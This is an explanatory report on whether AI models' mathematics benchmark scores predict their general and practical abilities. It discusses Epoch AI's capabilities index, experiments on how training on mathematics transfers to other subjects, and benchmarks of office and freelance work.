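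A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. If one model took tests A and B and another took tests B and C, their scores on B make it possible to compare A with C. Because the difficulties are estimated from the scores, nobody has to decide in advance that FrontierMath is harder than GSM8K.

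The units are arbitrary, since adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty does not change any predicted score. Epoch AI fixes the published scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. It has also replaced the original fitting procedure with a Bayesian one, which, according to its *Methodology*, builds uncertainty into the estimates.

Ho and colleagues describe each model with a single number for simplicity, and acknowledge that this cannot describe a model fully. The number predicts scores well on most benchmarks, but the exceptions follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Some of Google's Gemini models did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and better on GeoBench.

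To measure such differences, Epoch AI also publishes scores for particular subjects, such as Math-ECI for mathematics and SWE-ECI for software engineering. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, each score keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimates a model's capability using only that subject's benchmarks. A model with an ECI of 155 and a Math-ECI of 160 does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with an ECI of 160. Because the mathematics benchmarks also count towards the general index, the two scores would agree to some extent even if ability in mathematics were unrelated to ability in other subjects.

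### Newer models are better at everything

A high correlation between mathematics and other work can arise without any connection between them among models of the same age. Suppose that two companies each release one model a year, and that one of them cares slightly more about mathematics and the other about office work:

| Year | Office specialist (mathematics, office work) | Mathematics specialist (mathematics, office work) |
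|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20, 24 | 24, 20 |
| 2025 | 50, 54 | 54, 50 |
| 2026 | 80, 84 | 84, 80 |

Across all six models, the correlation between mathematics and office work scores is about 0.99, but within each year it is −1. Either score is therefore enough to tell whether a model dates from 2024 or 2026. However, an office manager who chose a 2026 model by its mathematics score would pick the worse one for office work.

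The same thing happens with children. Among pupils aged 5 to 15, spelling scores correlate strongly with long-jump distances, because older children are better at both. Within a single class, the correlation may be close to zero.

Epoch AI gives this warning about its own correlations. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a person would take. Its results run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Ho and colleagues found that FrontierMath scores predicted 97% of the variation in METR's measure (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for the benchmarks they could check. This is weak evidence that advanced mathematics is an exceptionally good guide to practical ability, because the figure rests on about ten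 models and Epoch AI mentions both FrontierMath and METR's measure as benchmarks on which current models differ despite high correlations overall.

Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time by fitting a straight line to the scores on each of five benchmarks by release date and keeping only each model's distance above or below the line. This tests whether a model that is good at mathematics for its release date is also good at other things for its release date. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation was still 0.71. Scores on GSM8K's word problems correlated at 0.90 with scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, but at only 0.47 with scores on GPQA Diamond. The harder contest problems in MATH correlated at 0.86 with GPQA Diamond.

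All ten correlations remained positive after allowing for release date, so the real models are unlike the invented ones in the table. However, there were only 19 models, and a straight line cannot fully remove a trend that speeds up or slows down. Companies also release small, cheap models alongside large, expensive ones, and allowing for the date does not correct for that difference.

The "fall" in Krakauer's title is the drop in the share of variation among models that the first component accounted for, from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% for those released in the following six months. Krakauer thinks the share fell because companies had all been building larger models with more data, and then began to specialise. This is plausible, but each period contained only seven models with complete results, so chance could account for much of the change.

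Krakauer also argues that specialisation involves trade-offs, so that gaining in one ability means losing in another. After he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. Arithmetic alone would produce nearly the same result. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the component, so after it is removed, each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. A model that is above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. Five equally variable scores under that constraint correlate at −0.25 on average, whether or not any trade-off exists.

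### Larger models are better at everything

Kearns examined how model size affects the correlation between tasks, using 4,395 open models with public parameter counts. The models had been tested on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes detecting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and keeping track of objects as people swap them. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Controlling for parameter count reduced it to 0.48.

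A conventional factor analysis of the same scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on it, and Kearns concluded that researchers had been mistaking size for a general ability. Kearns's own statistical model included size as a separate variable and allowed for scores flattening out near the top and bottom of the scale. It produced two large factors instead of one dominant factor, accounting for 41% and 36% of the shared variation, and a smaller one accounting for 14%.

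Another result in the thesis weakens this argument. When Kearns accounted for the flattening but not for size, the three main factors came out at 41%, 37% and 14%, so no single factor dominated even before size was considered. The fall in the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48 is better evidence that size matters. It probably understates the effect of scale, because models with the same number of parameters may have had very different amounts of training.

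If scale makes models better at both mathematics and other tasks, a mathematics score can still show which model is better overall, but it gives no reason to expect extra training in mathematics to improve anything else.

### What one number leaves out

After finding the first component in its wider collection of benchmarks, Epoch AI looked for the largest pattern in the remaining variation. This second component was high for models that did well on agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps, for example by operating a computer or doing simulated office work. It was low for models that did well at understanding video and on FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

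This component was only slightly larger than expected from random data. Epoch AI had also filled gaps in the table with estimates from similar models, which could have made some patterns look stronger than they were. But the pattern matches Anthropic's focus on coding and has appeared again in later data. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude scored above their general ECI in software engineering and below it in mathematics. By May 2026 the mathematics gap had almost closed. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had a Math-ECI within one point of their general score, but they kept their advantage in software.

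Four months later, the best model in mathematics again did not lead in software. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a record Math-ECI of 170 in September 2026. Astra also had the highest general ECI, 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but Fable led on SWE-ECI by 167 to 164. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own tests, gave both models 62 on its index of coding agents.

These gaps are small compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A company still using Claude 3.5 Sonnet would gain a great deal from switching to either of the new models. If it used mathematics scores to choose between the two for writing software, it would pick Astra, but the software benchmarks don't support that choice.

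### Why the scores rise together

Epoch AI offers two possible explanations for the general factor, "deep" and "contingent". If the deep explanation is right, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so raising it makes the model better at everything. If the contingent explanation is right, the abilities are separate, and the scores rise together only because customers want them all and developers work on each one.

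Some AI systems have been good at only one task, and others at many. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict text from the internet, yet they beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

Epoch AI considers the Claude pattern weak evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models became exceptional at advanced mathematics only later, perhaps after it had worked on that too. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would be less necessary if improvement in one area spread easily to the rest. But a company might buy such material even if improvement did spread, to make progress in those industries sooner.

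Testing models on an unusual task that no developer had prepared them for could help tell the explanations apart. If a deep ability exists, the models with the highest general scores should still do best, but if the general factor is contingent on what developers prepare models for, their advantage should shrink or vanish. But outsiders rarely know what a model has trained on, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual for it. People also pay more attention to new benchmarks on which the best models do badly, which could make the general factor look weaker than it is.

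Haznitrama and colleagues came close to running this test. They gave ten models adapted versions of three psychological tests, including one that involves sorting cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. Few developers are likely to have prepared their models for that. The models' average scores on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation would predict.

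One exception in the experiment was Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the player chooses the shape that completes a pattern in a grid. When the models saw these puzzles as pictures, their scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with their scores on the standard benchmarks. GPT-5 solved 28% and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 49%, while people average 81%. The pictures came from a public dataset, so some developers may have trained their models on similar ones, and ten models are too few to settle the matter. But psychologists regard Raven's matrices as one of the best single measures of general intelligence in people, and a person who did as well as GPT-5 in mathematics would be very unlikely to fail most of them.

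Both explanations may be partly right. Training on a vast range of text could give a model a broad ability that helps with nearly everything, while later training adds narrower skills. The more the general factor depends on companies paying for progress in every subject at once, the less reliable mathematics scores would be as a guide to other abilities if that spending changed.

Researchers cannot tell from tables of scores how much each explanation contributes, because the scores would look much the same under either. To find out, they need to train a model on mathematics alone and then test it on other subjects.

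## Does training a model on mathematics improve its other abilities?

Training a model only on mathematics can raise its scores in science, programming and planning, but these gains are smaller than those in mathematics and less reliable. They depend on the training method, the model and the ability being tested. Much of the improvement seems to come from models making better use of abilities they already had.

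### An audit of published models

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first compared more than 20 open reasoning models, all trained by other developers, with the models those developers had started from. They used four tests of mathematics, four of other kinds of reasoning, such as programming and planning, and four of what they called non-reasoning tasks, such as following instructions.

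To express how much of a model's progress in mathematics carried over, they defined a Transferability Index. For each group of tests, they first took the average relative gain:

gain = average of (score after − score before) / (score before)

The index is then

Transferability Index = 100 × (gain in the group) / (gain in mathematics)

An index of 50 means that the group's scores rose half as much, in percentage terms, as mathematics scores. A negative index means that the group's scores fell while mathematics scores rose.

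The models differed more clearly by training method than by size or family. In the published table, all nine models trained with supervised fine-tuning have a negative index for non-reasoning tasks, from −3.1 to −166.3. Five of the six trained with reinforcement learning have a positive index. The exception is DAPO-Qwen-32B, whose score for following instructions fell from 83.8% to 59.8%.

This comparison is not quite fair, because the two sets of models started differently. All six reinforcement learning models began as base models, which have had pretraining but little or no training as assistants. Seven of the nine fine-tuned models began as assistants, so they had more ability to lose. On HaluEval, a test of spotting invented facts, the assistant version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.6% and the base version scored 17.2%.

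### One model, two kinds of training

To remove such differences, Huan and colleagues trained copies of a single base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts at each problem. Another learned by supervised fine-tuning on long worked answers from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, after the researchers had thrown out the answers that were wrong. These are the scores, in per cent:

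| Test | Subject | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| OlympiadBench | Mathematics | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
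| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA | Healthcare exams | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| CoQA | Conversation about a text | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval | Spotting invented facts | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

The copy trained with reinforcement learning improved on every test. The fine-tuned copy did nearly as well on three of the four mathematics tests and improved in science and planning, but it got worse at programming, and its scores fell sharply on all four non-reasoning tasks.

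These losses may not mean that the model lost knowledge. HaluEval asks yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would score about 50%. A score of 2.3% suggests that the model was failing to give a usable answer. One published transcript shows how this can happen. The researchers asked for a resignation email and told the model to repeat the request before writing anything else. The reinforcement learning copy did so and wrote a polite letter. The fine-tuned copy began "Okay, so I need to write an email", went over the instructions for more than 3,000 tokens, and never wrote the email. It had learned to deliberate at length, which suits olympiad problems, and did so on every task.

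Huan and colleagues also measured how much each kind of training had changed the model's choice of words. In the email task, 158 tokens in the fine-tuned copy's answer ranked differently among the likely next tokens than they had in the original model, compared with 14 for the reinforcement learning copy. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, so each update changes it only slightly, while imitation shifts it towards another model's style. The 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* revises the original conclusion accordingly, attributing the transfer to training on the model's own answers, whether by reinforcement learning or supervised learning.

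Huan and colleagues may also have stopped supervised fine-tuning too early, after one and a half passes through their worked answers. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that performance in other subjects can fall at first and recover as fine-tuning continues, so a researcher who stops early may record a temporary loss.

### How a low starting score inflates the index

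The scores in the table are enough to recalculate the index. For the reinforcement learning copy, the four mathematics scores rose by 328%, 309%, 45% and 21%, an average of 176%. The non-reasoning scores rose by an average of 52%, which gives an index of 29.3, matching the published figure. The other reasoning scores rose by an average of 148%, which gives 83.9, but the published figure is 79.6.

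Both figures are so high because of one test, ACPBench, and that matters more than the discrepancy. The ACPBench score went from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of 511%, while the other three tests in its group gained 35%, 37% and 7%. Without ACPBench, the index is 15.0. Similarly, the non-reasoning index falls from 29.3 to 4.6 without CoQA. The fine-tuned copy's index for other reasoning is 85.7, slightly higher than the reinforcement learning copy's, but it falls to −0.5 without ACPBench.

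A relative gain divides by the starting score, so one test on which the model began near zero can outweigh all the others. In a more extreme case from the audit, Qwen2.5-1.5B-SimpleRL, a very small model, rose from 0.3% to 1.3% on CoQA and from 1.1% to 2.1% on HaluEval, and fell on the other two non-reasoning tests. Its non-reasoning index is still 104.5, as if everything it gained in mathematics had carried over. The index also divides by the gain in mathematics, which distorts it when that gain is small. A third copy of Qwen3-14B-Base, which imitated shorter answers, improved by fewer than five points on average in mathematics and has an index of 741.5 for other reasoning.

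Low starting scores may also be wrong. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model on Huan and colleagues' mathematics problems. Before training, the model scored 54.3% on ACPBench in their test, compared with 10.7% in Huan and colleagues' test. After reinforcement learning, it scored 66.1%, close to the 65.4% in the earlier experiment. The base model could probably already plan fairly well, and the 10.7% score was too low, perhaps because the answers were not in the expected form. With 54.3% as the starting score, Huan and colleagues' index for other reasoning would be about 14.

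Gains are steadier when measured in percentage points. The reinforcement learning copy gained an average of 26 points in mathematics, 9.5 on the reasoning tests other than ACPBench, and 4 on the non-reasoning tests other than CoQA. By this measure, about a third of the progress in mathematics carried over to other reasoning, and much less to non-reasoning tasks.

### The same problems, a different model

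A later experiment by Cheng, Huang and colleagues only partly reproduced this modest transfer. Reinforcement learning on mathematics again made Qwen better at science, programming and planning. But its score for following instructions, which had risen slightly in the earlier study, fell from 66.2% to 59.6%. Its score for using software tools fell from 30.9% to 22.7%, and its score on one test of when to refuse harmful requests fell from 74.0% to 66.3%.

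The researchers also gave the problems to Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model of similar size. On several tests the two models moved in opposite directions:

| Test | Qwen3-14B-Base | Gemma-3-12B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| Using tools (ToolUse) | −8.2 | +9.3 |

Gemma had already been trained as an assistant, and it gained only two to four points on the best-known mathematics tests, so there was less progress to carry over. Still, a developer could not have predicted from the Qwen results how the same training would affect Gemma. Hu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Breaking Barriers* after comparing many published models and training some of their own. They found that gains from reinforcement learning carried over inconsistently and could vanish in subjects that require a different pattern of reasoning.

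### Long worked answers and short ones

The form of the mathematical training also matters. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of training models on mathematics. Extra pretraining on mathematical text had mixed results. After this training, DeepSeekMath beat its counterpart on six of eight general reasoning tests, while Rho-Math did better than its counterpart on four and worse on four. Fine-tuning on short worked answers made each of two models worse on six of the eight tests, though usually by less than three points.

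Training on long worked answers had a very different effect. LIMO is a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fine-tuned on 817 mathematics problems, with solutions that include checks and alternative approaches. The fine-tuning raised the model's scores on all six general tests that Zhou and colleagues gave it. On ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about matters such as who lives in which house, its score rose from 26.4% to 44.5%. Its answers also became much longer, growing from an average of 414 tokens to 2,303 on LogiQA, a test of logical reading. The gains may come from learning to take more time and check its work, since a model can hardly learn much logic from 817 mathematics problems.

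Zhou and colleagues tested this idea with another model, s1.1, which had learned from 1,000 questions, most of them mathematical. They had GPT-4o shorten the worked answers and then trained the original model again on the same questions. With the long answers, its LogiQA score had risen from 65.4% to 73.9%. With the short ones it fell to 59.6%, and the model also got worse on four of the other five general tests. Since the questions were identical, the difference must have come from the answers. (Shortening them probably removed some of the checking too, so the experiment cannot separate length from care.)

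The habit can also make a model worse at following instructions, which these reasoning tests do not measure. Huan and colleagues found that the larger s1.1 model's score on following instructions had dropped from 79.1% to 52.8%, while LIMO's had dropped by only about three points.

### Is mathematics a better teacher than other subjects?

If training on mathematics improved reasoning in general, it should help with every subject that needs reasoning. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested this with Guru, a collection of problems in six subjects: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, predicting what code will do, and reading tables. They trained two Qwen models on 3,000 problems from one subject at a time and tested each resulting model on all six.

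Qwen improved at mathematics, programming and science whichever subject it practised, but it improved at the other three subjects mainly when it practised them directly. The researchers suggest that Qwen had seen a lot of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so almost any practice brought out this knowledge, while it had to learn the unfamiliar subjects from scratch. Transfer was also weaker on the hardest tests, even in the familiar subjects. *When Domains Interact* (2026) describes much the same pattern in a smaller Qwen model.

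In these experiments, mathematics benefited readily from training on other subjects, but this does not show that training on mathematics improves other subjects. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) provides some evidence that it does. It reports that, of four subjects, mathematics was the most helpful to train on for improving the others and the hardest to improve by training on the others. However, the paper compared guaranteed minimum accuracies, not the scores themselves.

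Training on harder mathematics problems can make transfer worse. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained one copy of the smaller Guru model on mathematics problems of mixed difficulty and another mostly on hard ones. The copy trained mostly on hard problems scored higher on AIME 2024 (21.7% versus 15.8%) but lower on HumanEval's programming tasks (73.1% versus 82.3%). A company that trains a model to top a mathematics leaderboard might therefore give up some ability at other tasks.

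They also compared their model trained on all six subjects with Open-Reasoner-Zero, a mathematics specialist built from the same 32-billion-parameter base. The specialist scored higher on AIME 2024 (47.5% to 34.9%) and graduate science (55.7% to 50.6%), but lower on programming and tables. On logic puzzles about houses and their occupants, it scored 0.5%, against 45.2% for the broadly trained model, so its skill at mathematics did not enable it to do that task. Random guesses would earn more than 0.5% under a rule that gives partial credit, so the specialist was probably not writing its answers in the required form.

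Training without mathematics can work about as well as training with it. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model that practised on ordinary chat requests, with another model judging its replies, did about as well in mathematics and science as one that practised on mathematics problems. Training on mathematics also does not reliably help with longer tasks. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models that had learned to solve mathematics problems from a fixed set of reference material did worse than the original model on BrowseComp-Plus, which tests research across many documents. A version that had learned to look things up for itself gained 1.7 points.

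### When the teacher matters more than the subject

Companies often train a smaller model with the help of a stronger one, and then a gain that seems to come from mathematics may really come from the teacher. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, studied a method called on-policy distillation. The student model writes its own answer, and for each token it receives the reward

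log(*p*<sub>teacher</sub> / *p*<sub>student</sub>)

where the two *p*s are the probabilities that the teacher and the student gave to that token. The reward is positive when the teacher would have been more likely than the student to write it. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the final answer is right.

Student models trained only on mathematics questions became almost as good at programming as their teacher model. Students trained on programming or science questions also improved at mathematics. The difficulty of the questions made little difference, and problems the teacher had failed on every attempt worked as well as problems it always solved.

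The results depended heavily on the teacher's own abilities. Training with JustRL, a teacher that was good at mathematics but worse at science than the student, lowered the student's science score whether the questions were about mathematics or science. Training with Nemotron, which was strong in science, raised the score in both cases. The student was learning the teacher's general way of answering, and the questions mainly gave it opportunities to do so.

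This held only when the teacher and student descended from the same original model. With an unrelated teacher, students learned programming much better from programming questions than from mathematics questions. In one experiment, Li and colleagues used an unrelated model to teach mathematics and a related one to teach science and instruction following. The larger the share of mathematics questions, the worse the student became at mathematics, because those questions replaced practice with the related teacher, from which it learned more.

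### New skills, longer answers or old abilities

There are three main explanations for why training a model on mathematics improves its other abilities. The model may learn to reason in new ways, it may learn to write longer and more careful answers, or it may learn to use abilities it already had.

Longer answers explain LIMO's results well, but they don't explain every gain from training on mathematics. Zhou and colleagues report that after reinforcement learning on mathematics, Qwen2.5-32B's LogiQA score rose from 54.8% to 63.9% with answers of almost the same length. Its HumanEval score rose from 79.8% to 91.4% with answers less than half as long.

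Part of those gains may come from the model learning to present its answers properly. Before training, the 32-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower than the 7-billion one on ARC, a set of school science questions, probably not because it knew less. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model's MATH-500 score rose from 13% to 55% after fine-tuning on other material, and much of the gain came from learning to put its answer where the grader looked for it. In "Spurious Rewards", training with random rewards raised Qwen's mathematics scores, which is also consistent with the idea that training brings out existing ability.

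Cheng, Huang and colleagues worked out how a model could get better at some new tasks and worse at others without learning anything new. They treat answering a question as choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. Training makes the strategies that succeed in mathematics more likely, and the change spreads to other questions that the model represents in a similar way. With one training question, their result is

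new probability ∝ old probability × (growth in training)<sup>*c*</sup>

Here the growth is the factor by which training multiplied the strategy's probability on the mathematics question, and *c* measures how similarly the model treats the two questions.

Suppose a model uses algebra half the time and trial and error the other half, and training on a mathematics problem shifts this to 90% and 10%. The growth factors are 1.8 and 0.2. On a logic puzzle with *c* = 0.5, the same training shifts the split from 50:50 to 75:25, which helps if the puzzle needs algebra and hurts if it needs trial and error. The formula comes from a simplified mathematical model of training, but it accounts for the uneven results above.

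To look for new skills, the researchers gave the models many attempts at each problem. If training only made a model better at choosing among its old strategies, the trained model should solve few problems that the original could not solve in 1,024 attempts. On AIME 2024, training raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 16% to 33%, but with 1,024 attempts the original solved 27 of the 30 problems and the trained model solved 25. On AIME 2025, the original solved 23 and the trained model solved 25.

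The best evidence that training on mathematics extends what a model can do in other areas comes from BoxNet, a planning task. The trained model solved 51% of the problems within 1,024 attempts, compared with 34% for the original model. The gain could still come from a strategy that the original model already had but used too rarely to show up in 1,024 attempts. In the Guru experiments, training also greatly extended the range of logic puzzles that the models could solve, but that training included logic puzzles.

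Whether training creates an ability or uncovers an existing one affects how far the benefit can go, though it may not matter to someone who wants a useful model. If practice in mathematics mostly uncovers abilities, the gains should shrink as fewer remain hidden, and practice in other subjects should uncover many of the same ones. The leading models of 2026 have already had intensive reinforcement learning in many subjects, so more mathematics would probably do less for them than it did for a base model without that training.

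### Would larger models behave differently?

The largest model in any of these experiments has 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1, which was already behind the leading models by the end of 2025, has 671 billion. Most of the experiments also trained for a few hundred steps or fewer and used Qwen models, whose pretraining data included unusually large amounts of mathematics.

Whether training on mathematics improves other abilities could depend on the model's size. The Guru models with 7 and 32 billion parameters showed similar patterns of transfer between subjects, which suggests the pattern is fairly stable. But when Cheng, Hao and colleagues gave them many attempts at AIME problems, the smaller model lost its advantage over its original version after 64 attempts, while the larger one kept its advantage throughout. Larger models may be better at discovering new methods during training,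 and these might be useful outside mathematics.

A leading company could test this by training one copy of its best base model on mathematics alone, but it has little commercial reason to do so. In the Guru experiments, training on a mixture of all six subjects produced scores about as good in each subject as training on that subject alone, so a company that wants a generally capable model would train on the mixture.

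## Do high scores show up as useful work?

If mathematics scores measured usefulness well, the models with the highest scores would also be the best at the many kinds of work customers want help with. Mathematicians have taken up AI quickly as scores have risen. In other jobs, newer models are clearly more useful than older ones, but models that get almost full marks in research mathematics still produce office work that an employer would send back.

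### How mathematicians use AI

The link between scores and useful work should be strongest in mathematics. Epoch AI counted how many new mathematics papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, acknowledged using AI. The share rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In 6% of papers, the authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

Part of this rise may come from more disclosure rather than more use. Guidance on the MIT Department of Mathematics website, for example, tells researchers to acknowledge any major contribution by AI, and as such rules spread, more authors will mention tools they were already using. But many researchers still use AI without disclosing it. Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026) describes an analysis of 5.2 million papers that found a large gap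 between use and disclosure. The true share of mathematicians using AI in August was therefore probably above 25%, but use may have grown less than sixfold since April.

Most of this help is modest. For *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, an Understanding AI reporter interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at their field's main congress in July 2026. They most often used AI to find techniques in parts of the literature they did not know. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student, used to face a 500-page textbook without knowing whether it would help him, but he now uses AI to find the results he needs. He also uses it to fill gaps in proofs, but he chooses the project and the methods himself.

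AI can save a mathematician time even when it is usually wrong. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how Ernest Ryu used ChatGPT on a question that had been open for 42 years. The question was whether a well-known method for finding the minimum of a function always converges. ChatGPT kept producing faulty proofs, but some of the steps before each error were correct and useful, and Ryu fed those back to it. He had a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours of work and a proof of the full result a few days later.

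Geordie Williamson, another mathematician in the article, can now run an experiment in 20 minutes that once took two weeks, although most of these experiments fail. If two weeks means 80 hours of work, AI saves him time as long as it succeeds more than once in 240 attempts. A model that failed that often would score poorly on most benchmarks.

Successes also get more attention than failures. Terence Tao describes "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Tao and three colleagues reported both when they tried 67 problems with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes programs and gradually improves them. It slightly improved on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. The team spent a day or two on each result, which might have taken an expert months.

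But solving problems is only part of a mathematician's job. In the 1970s William Thurston proved several important theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. He later wrote that he hadn't explained his ideas well enough, and that other mathematicians left the field as a result. Tao warned at the congress that AI might soon prove a major theorem that no person could understand or explain. A benchmark that checks only whether a proof is correct would give such a proof full marks.

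### Office tasks and freelance projects

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to test models on professional work. According to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output and chose 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on computers. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, which take a professional about seven hours each on average. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote for a customer from a price list while following international health standards. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie.

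GPT-5 did more than twice as well on GDPval as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). By February 2026, judges preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to a professional's in 60% of comparisons and rated another 14% as ties.

These results are less impressive than they sound, because the tasks are tidier than most office work. Each one comes with all the necessary instructions and files, and the model makes one attempt without asking questions. About 5% of the tasks have also become easier since they were written. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which a model can now write using articles about what happened.

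The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI on projects that clients paid freelancers to complete through the website Upwork. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists 240 projects in 23 fields, with a total value of more than $140,000. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI. Some were far larger, such as a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations, which took 60 hours. The automation rate is the share of projects for which human judges decide that a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

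The best system passed on only 2.5% of projects when the benchmark appeared in October 2025. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 of the 240, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. (A slightly higher early figure for Fable 5, 16.1%, covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the testing, as 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reported.)

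Better models were only one reason for the improvement. The first systems had an hour for each project and little of the software they needed. The later ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had $150 to spend per project, while the other two models had $50.

Results depend heavily on which work a benchmark includes. GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 71% of GDPval comparisons but completed only 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index projects. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index is weighted towards design, video and other work that judges can assess by looking or listening. Neither percentage measures the share of all jobs, or even of all computer work, that a model can do.

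Whether AI's work is useful also depends on the standard required. In an MIT study that Fortune (2026) describes, AI models from late 2025 produced minimally sufficient work on about 65% of tasks, but their chance of producing superior work did not exceed 50% at any task length.

### Does the best model in mathematics do the best work?

GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics in September 2026, and OpenAI also described it as the state of the art in professional work. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared it with OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on several tests of work:

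| Test | Kind of work | Astra's result compared with Sol's |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Office projects lasting several weeks | About 90 Elo points higher |
| Terminal-Bench v4.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 59% against 40% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Business workflows | 69% against 60% |
| GDP.pdf | Reasoning about professional documents | 31% against 27% |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 68% against 72% |
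| GDPval-AA v2 | Tasks adapted from GDPval | About 45 Elo points lower |

Elo points measure how often one competitor beats another. On the usual scale, a 90-point lead means winning about 63% of comparisons, and a 45-point lead means winning about 56%.

Astra was better at most of this work, as expected of a newer model that is stronger in mathematics. Its loss on GDPval-AA seems due more to how it worked than to its ability. It averaged 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1, so it may have stopped too early. Sol also remained the best model at presenting its work on AA-Briefcase. Thoroughness on an office task and clear presentation don't affect the mark for a correct numerical answer in mathematics.

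The GDPval-AA result needs some caution because Artificial Analysis used another AI model as the judge, at least in early 2026. The Center for AI Safety tested an AI judge on the Remote Labor Index and found that it overstated the automation rates of new models by a factor of two to three. But its ranking of the models nearly matched that of human judges, with a rank correlation of 0.90. AI judges may therefore be good enough to rank models even when they greatly overstate how well all of them perform.

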